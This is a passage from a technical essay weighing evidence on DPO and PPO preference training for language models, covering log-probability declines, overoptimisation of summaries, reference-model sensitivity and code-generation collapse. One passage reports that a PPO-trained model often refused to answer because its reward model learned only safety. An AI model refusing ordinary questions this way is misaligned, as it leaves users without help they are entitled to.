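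In an appendix, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues argue that when the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, the total probability of out-of-distribution responses must increase, because all probabilities sum to one. This is correct, but the increase cannot exceed the pair's probability before training. Almost any visible change in a model's behaviour must therefore come from probability moving between unseen responses. An exception is a model that has memorised its training answers, because those answers can end up with substantial probability.

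The third premise therefore has almost no content for long responses. The useful question is which unseen responses gain probability, and whether they are worse than those that lose it. A tabular policy cannot help answer this, because training it multiplies the probability of every unseen response by the same factor.

We could still apply the bandit to language models by letting each action stand for a class of responses. Suppose a prompt asks for something dangerous, and the reference model refuses 40% of the time, complies 40% of the time and writes nonsense 20% of the time. None of these probabilities is tiny, and a pair with one refusal and one compliant answer looks like a comparison of $y_1$ with $y_2$. But the bandit describes training only if the network treats all refusals like the one in the pair and all compliant answers like the other, an assumption about generalisation that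 we cannot test in the bandit itself. Razin and colleagues found a case where this assumption failed. Training on pairs, most of which ranked one refusal above another, made refusals as a class less common.

### What a falling log-probability can mean

*Rethinking DPO* tracked the probabilities of paired responses in a real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback (roughly 640 pairs) with $\beta = 0.1$. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, with the rejected responses falling faster. The log of their summed probability declined steadily. The paper infers that probability moved to out-of-distribution responses, but it did not measure where the probability went.

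Because the pair held almost no probability at the start, this decline shows a direction but not an amount. The paper has a better argument, which is that the decline probably extends to responses similar to the pair in wording or meaning. Such responses could together hold a lot of probability. Whether they lost much of it depends on how the decline is spread over tokens, as two extreme cases show:

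- Every token of a 200-token answer becomes 10% less likely. The answer's log-probability falls by 21, which makes it 1.4 billion times less likely. The model would still write similar text, with somewhat more variation.
- The first token alone becomes 1.4 billion times less likely. The log-probability again falls by 21, but now the model almost never writes any answer that starts this way, good or bad.

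Plots of log-probabilities for each token position would distinguish these cases, whereas a total for the whole response does not.

The same experiment included three modified losses. DPO+NLL adds a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. DPOP penalises the policy when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference. BDPO, the paper's own method, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference's, so that driving it to zero achieves less. Here are the results after 100 epochs:

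| Method | Log-probability of chosen responses | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | fell | 372 |
| DPO+NLL | rose | 347 |
| DPOP | rose | 240 |
| BDPO | rose | 177 |

The KL divergence is more informative about unseen responses, because it averages over text the trained model generates. By this measure, DPO+NLL moved the model nearly as far as DPO did, even though DPO+NLL pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 100%. When asked to solve $X^2 + 3 = 12$, the DPOP model answered 0.8, while the BDPO model answered 3 or −3. The paper describes the DPO and DPO+NLL models as showing signs of overfitting. This is only one prompt, but it shows that a model can learn to favour the chosen responses and still give a wrong answer elsewhere.

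The theory behind BDPO illustrates how a sensible target in a bandit can be a bad one for text. With a single preference pair, the BDPO loss reaches its minimum only if the policy gives the chosen response a probability of 1. That is the right target when $y_1$ is the best of three actions, but a language model that met it would produce the same training example every time it saw the prompt.

Training for 100 epochs on so few pairs is also far from normal use. With three epochs on the full dataset and lower learning rates, DPO raised the fine-tuned 0.5B model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 23.0 to 25.3. BDPO reached 27.2. Each configuration was run only once, and with IFEval's 541 prompts, a prompt-level score near 20% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The ranking of the methods is therefore uncertain, but the DPO model showed no sign of collapse.

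A fall in the log-probability of chosen responses is an unreliable sign on its own that a model is getting worse, because it may accompany improvement. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues plotted the quality of summaries against how far the log-probability of held-out chosen responses had fallen. Quality first rose as the log-probability fell, then declined after a certain point.

### Summaries that get better and then worse

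These results come from a larger study of overoptimisation, where further training improves the objective but makes the outputs worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of $\beta$, and trained for one epoch. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

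For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference grew. Runs with weak regularisation often performed best a quarter of the way through the epoch and then got worse, while the divergence kept rising. The 1B model got worse almost immediately. The 6.9B model was more robust, particularly with IPO, which also kept the divergence lower than DPO did. An appendix has similar curves for DPO and SLiC with Gemma2-2B on a dialogue dataset.

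The timing does not fit the toy examples well. At a batch size of 128, an epoch has about 720 steps, so a quarter of it is about 180. The learning rate increased over the first 150 steps, so these runs peaked soon after it reached its full value, when the model had not yet been trained on most of the pairs, or on any of them twice. The tree experiment trained on the same pair repeatedly, whereas any harm in the summarisation runs must have come from how updates on some pairs generalised to other prompts.

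Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss having many solutions, some of which favour out-of-distribution responses. They may be right, but their experiments do not isolate this cause.

The summarisation experiments measured win rates and KL divergence, but did not identify which kinds of summary gained probability. KL divergence grows whether a model moves towards better or worse text. The total probability of summaries absent from the preference data must have been almost exactly one at every checkpoint, so it cannot explain why one checkpoint was better than another.

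Reward-model pipelines also show the same rise and fall. An earlier study of RLHF by Gao, Schulman and Hilton modelled it with the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $R$ is quality and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The formula fits the summarisation results too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. (A quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the particular formula matters little.) If both methods follow the same curve, the curve cannot show that the cause is specific to DPO.

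One rival explanation is that a model may learn that longer summaries tend to win and apply this too broadly. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that length accounted for more of the variation in the implicit reward when the model was smaller or the KL budget tighter. But a version of DPO that corrects for length also overoptimised, so length is at most part of the cause. The researchers also suggest that errors in the value of unseen tokens contribute, but they have no direct test of this.

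An experiment that changed only the coverage of the pairs would be more convincing. It could keep the number of comparisons fixed and replace some with comparisons that include the model's typical mistakes. The decline should then come later or disappear if uncompared mistakes cause it.

One finding does match a toy prediction closely. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs had no clear relationship to summary quality. The bandit policy likewise ranked $y_1$ and $y_2$ correctly while putting 96% of its probability on $y_3$.

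### Moving the reference closer to the data

In 2024, Xu and colleagues tested whether DPO does worse when the reference policy rarely produces responses like those in the preference pairs. They ran DPO and PPO from two reference models on each of two datasets, SafeRLHF (pairs labelled for helpfulness and safety) and APPS (programming problems).

| Task and measure | Reference | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
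| SafeRLHF, safe responses | Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general dataset | 55.4% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | The same model, further tuned on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | 99.6% |
| APPS, solved within five attempts | Code Llama 13B, pretrained only | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| APPS, solved within five attempts | Code Llama 13B, fine-tuned | 12.8% | 15.1% |

DPO depended much more on the reference than PPO did. The bandit examples also show that DPO is sensitive to the reference. The policy that put 96% on $y_3$ started from a reference that gave the chosen response a probability of 0.0001. If the reference had been (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the same labels would have left 2% on $y_3$. In the tabular calculation, however, an exact reward-model pipeline is as sensitive to the reference as DPO, whereas PPO was less sensitive. PPO's advantage must therefore come from something outside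 that calculation, such as a reward model that generalises better than the policy.

Part of DPO's improvement also came directly from the extra fine-tuning. In Xu and colleagues' main SafeRLHF results, the fine-tuned Llama 2 model has a safety rate of 52.1% before any preference training, compared with 41.6% for the Alpaca model. This fine-tuned model is probably the one further tuned on safe responses. If so, about 10 of the 16 points that DPO gained from the change of reference were already present in the starting model.

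The APPS figures need a similar correction. Xu and colleagues report separate scores for three difficulty levels, and weighting them 1:3:1 reproduces PPO's average of 15.1%. With the same weights, the fine-tuned model scores 12.7% without any preference training. DPO's result, which the paper gives as 12.8% in one table and 12.0% in another, is no real improvement on that starting point. With the pretrained reference, DPO seems to have made the model much worse, since the pretrained model reaches about 8.5% when its prompt includes a few solved examples.

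The APPS training pairs may also have changed with the reference policy. Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from the base model and labelled them using test cases. When none was correct, they took the chosen program from the dataset. A weaker base model fails more often, so more of its pairs would have paired a dataset solution with the model's own attempt. This makes it hard to tell how much of the damage came from the reference policy and how much from the pairs.

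### Competitive programming: the clearest collapse

On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, DPO destroyed the ability that the model already had. The measure allows a model to write 1,000 programs for each problem, check them against public tests and submit ten. Code Llama 34B solved the following shares of the test problems:

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.2% |
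| DPO on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

Xu and colleagues observed that the DPO model wrote many meaningless snippets of code after one epoch. This is the strongest evidence in their paper for the fourth premise, because the meaningless code replaced programs that sometimes worked and was presumably not among the programs compared in the preference data.

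The comparison with PPO is less informative because PPO did not use a learned reward model here. It received a reward of 10 when a program passed all the test cases and 0 otherwise. In the bandit, this would correspond to giving PPO the true reward of $y_3$, which the reward-model pipeline has to estimate. The result therefore shows the value of reliable feedback on new samples, but not whether a reward model fitted to the same pairs would have protected the policy.

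The results for iterative DPO make the collapse harder to explain by missing comparisons alone. This method repeatedly collects labels for the model's own samples, and here it also used test cases to label them. It did better than ordinary DPO but ended far below the fine-tuned model, and on APPS it also scored below fine-tuning for all three model sizes. Near-perfect labels on the model's own programs were evidently not enough to prevent this. The training settings may have contributed. Xu and colleagues trained DPO for one epoch on code because it was making the model worse, whereas they ran PPO for 16 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score.

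The result on dialogue was much milder. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answer in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 16%, with ties in the rest, so training on fixed pairs clearly improved the model. When PPO and DPO were compared directly on 100 prompts, PPO won 42 times and DPO won 30. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five.

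### What PPO's lead depends on

Xu and colleagues credit PPO's robustness in the 8-by-8 test to its KL penalty, but their language-model results count against this explanation. They trained PPO on HH-RLHF at several values of $\beta$, including zero, which removes the penalty. They scored the models with a reward model that they had not used in training, which gives the fine-tuned model a score of 0.532.

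| $\beta$ | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.705 | not applicable |
| 0.05 | 0.720 | 0.609 |
| 0.1 | 0.718 | 0.611 |
| 0.2 | 0.629 | 0.597 |

PPO clearly outperformed DPO even without a penalty, and the strongest penalty nearly removed its lead. The penalty mattered more on APPS, where PPO scored 13.0% without it and 15.1% at $\beta = 0.1$. In both cases, keeping only the best checkpoint could have provided some of the protection that the penalty otherwise would.

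PPO also needed careful tuning. With a batch size of 64 and none of the paper's improvements, it reduced Code Llama 34B's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. With the improvements, the score rose to 44.4%. One improvement let the reference model slowly follow the policy, which weakens the KL penalty's restraint.

Filtering the preference data can reverse the ranking of PPO and DPO. Xu and colleagues removed the pairs with two unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, and then the pairs with two safe ones. After this, DPO produced safe responses 95.8% of the time and PPO 94.9%, and DPO was also much more helpful, with a score of −2.86 against −8.04. PPO's reward model learned only about safety from the remaining pairs, so the PPO model often refused to answer. This is what the bandits predict when a reward model gives a high score to the wrong response. The PPO runs appear to have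 started from the Alpaca model and the DPO runs from the model further tuned on safe responses, so this comparison is not exact either.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made a more controlled comparison. They started both methods from the same fine-tuned model, Tülu 2 13B, and used the same labelled pairs to train the DPO model and PPO's reward model. PPO generated its own responses to the prompts from those pairs. The table shows average scores over six categories, including factual knowledge and safety. The starting model averaged 56.8.

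| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of data made much more difference, with average scores after DPO ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. PPO's largest average gain was 2.9 points in coding, but it lost 2.5 points on truthfulness. It also gained 2.3 points on safety, but only because of Chatbot Arena, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. Without that dataset, PPO was slightly behind.

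These differences are small compared with the 28 to 44 points that separated the methods on SafeRLHF, so DPO can fail badly but typically does not. PPO's 0.7-point lead also does not show that DPO moved probability to worse unseen responses, because PPO also benefits from a separate reward model and from generating new text.

Ivison and colleagues confirmed what the toy example with polite and curt answers suggested about additional prompts. PPO training on prompts from a set of school mathematics problems raised the score on that benchmark from 46% to 62% when the reward model was large. With a smaller reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, unfamiliar prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own prompts. In a test with Llama 3 8B, adding mathematics and coding prompts reduced the average over all categories from 65.8 to 58.9, even with the large reward model. PPO therefore also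 depends on how well the reward model generalises to responses that nobody has compared.

### Fresh pairs and borrowed pairs

Online DPO can separate the benefit of new samples from the benefit of PPO itself. Xu and colleagues' iterative version on HH-RLHF used a learned reward model to label the policy's own responses. It scored 0.678, compared with 0.611 for ordinary DPO and 0.718 for PPO, so training on fresh pairs closed about three-fifths of the gap. On SafeRLHF, iterative DPO matched PPO's safety rate of 99.9%, but its answers were much less helpful. New samples therefore help a great deal on some measures but do not account for all of PPO's advantage.

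In their survey of these methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe the choice between online and offline data as perhaps the most consequential one. They attribute PPO's advantage to coverage, arguing that good responses missing from a fixed dataset receive no gradient signal. In a language model, however, training on other responses still changes the probabilities of the missing ones because they share parameters. Missing comparisons therefore make the result unpredictable but don't necessarily prevent improvement.

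Results with UltraFeedback suggest that the first toy examples do not directly predict what happens when a language model is trained on other models' responses. The responses in UltraFeedback come from many different models, yet DPO on this dataset raised Tülu 2's average by 4.2 points, more than any other dataset did. Some developers of recent open models also use preference pairs that their own model did not generate, such as the strong and weak Qwen 3 responses that Lambert describes for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3.

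Pairs of responses from a strong and a weak model may work because the two models probably differ in accuracy, clarity and detail, so learning to prefer the stronger model's responses is useful in general. Two samples from the same model may differ only in some irrelevant respect, as in the refusal experiment. This is a guess about generalisation, and testing it would require training the same model on both kinds of pair with equally reliable labels.

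### The toy predictions beside the evidence

| Prediction from the small examples | Evidence from language models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| With shared parameters, both responses in a pair can lose probability | Log-probabilities in *Rethinking DPO* | Confirmed |
| The chosen response may recover if training continues | A steady decline over 100 epochs in the same experiment | Not seen |
| A policy can rank pairs correctly and still generate poor responses | Ranking accuracy and summary quality unrelated among Pythia models of one size | Confirmed |
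| IPO's finite target limits divergence from the reference | Lower KL divergence in the Pythia runs | Confirmed |
| A reference far from the chosen responses makes DPO riskier | SafeRLHF and APPS | Supported, but extra fine-tuning also helped |
| DPO and the reward-model pipeline depend equally on the reference | PPO's scores on the same tasks changed little | Contradicted |
| Extra prompts help only if the reward model generalises well to them | Ivison and colleagues' mathematics and mixed prompts | Confirmed |
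| Training moves probability to worse unseen responses | Meaningless code on CodeContests; better answers on HH-RLHF | Varies by task |
| Missing comparisons cause the harm | No experiment here changed coverage alone | Untested |

The contradicted prediction applies to tabular policies with an exact second stage. The result shows that language models and practical PPO runs do not meet those conditions, but it does not refute the mathematics.

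Testing the last row would require counting how often the models write each kind of answer. Researchers could start from one model and train it separately with offline DPO, online DPO and PPO, using the same labels. At every checkpoint, they could sample a few hundred answers to each prompt and have judges sort them into classes such as correct answers, familiar mistakes and nonsense. Repeating the runs with comparisons that include the familiar mistakes would show whether those mistakes had spread because such comparisons were missing.
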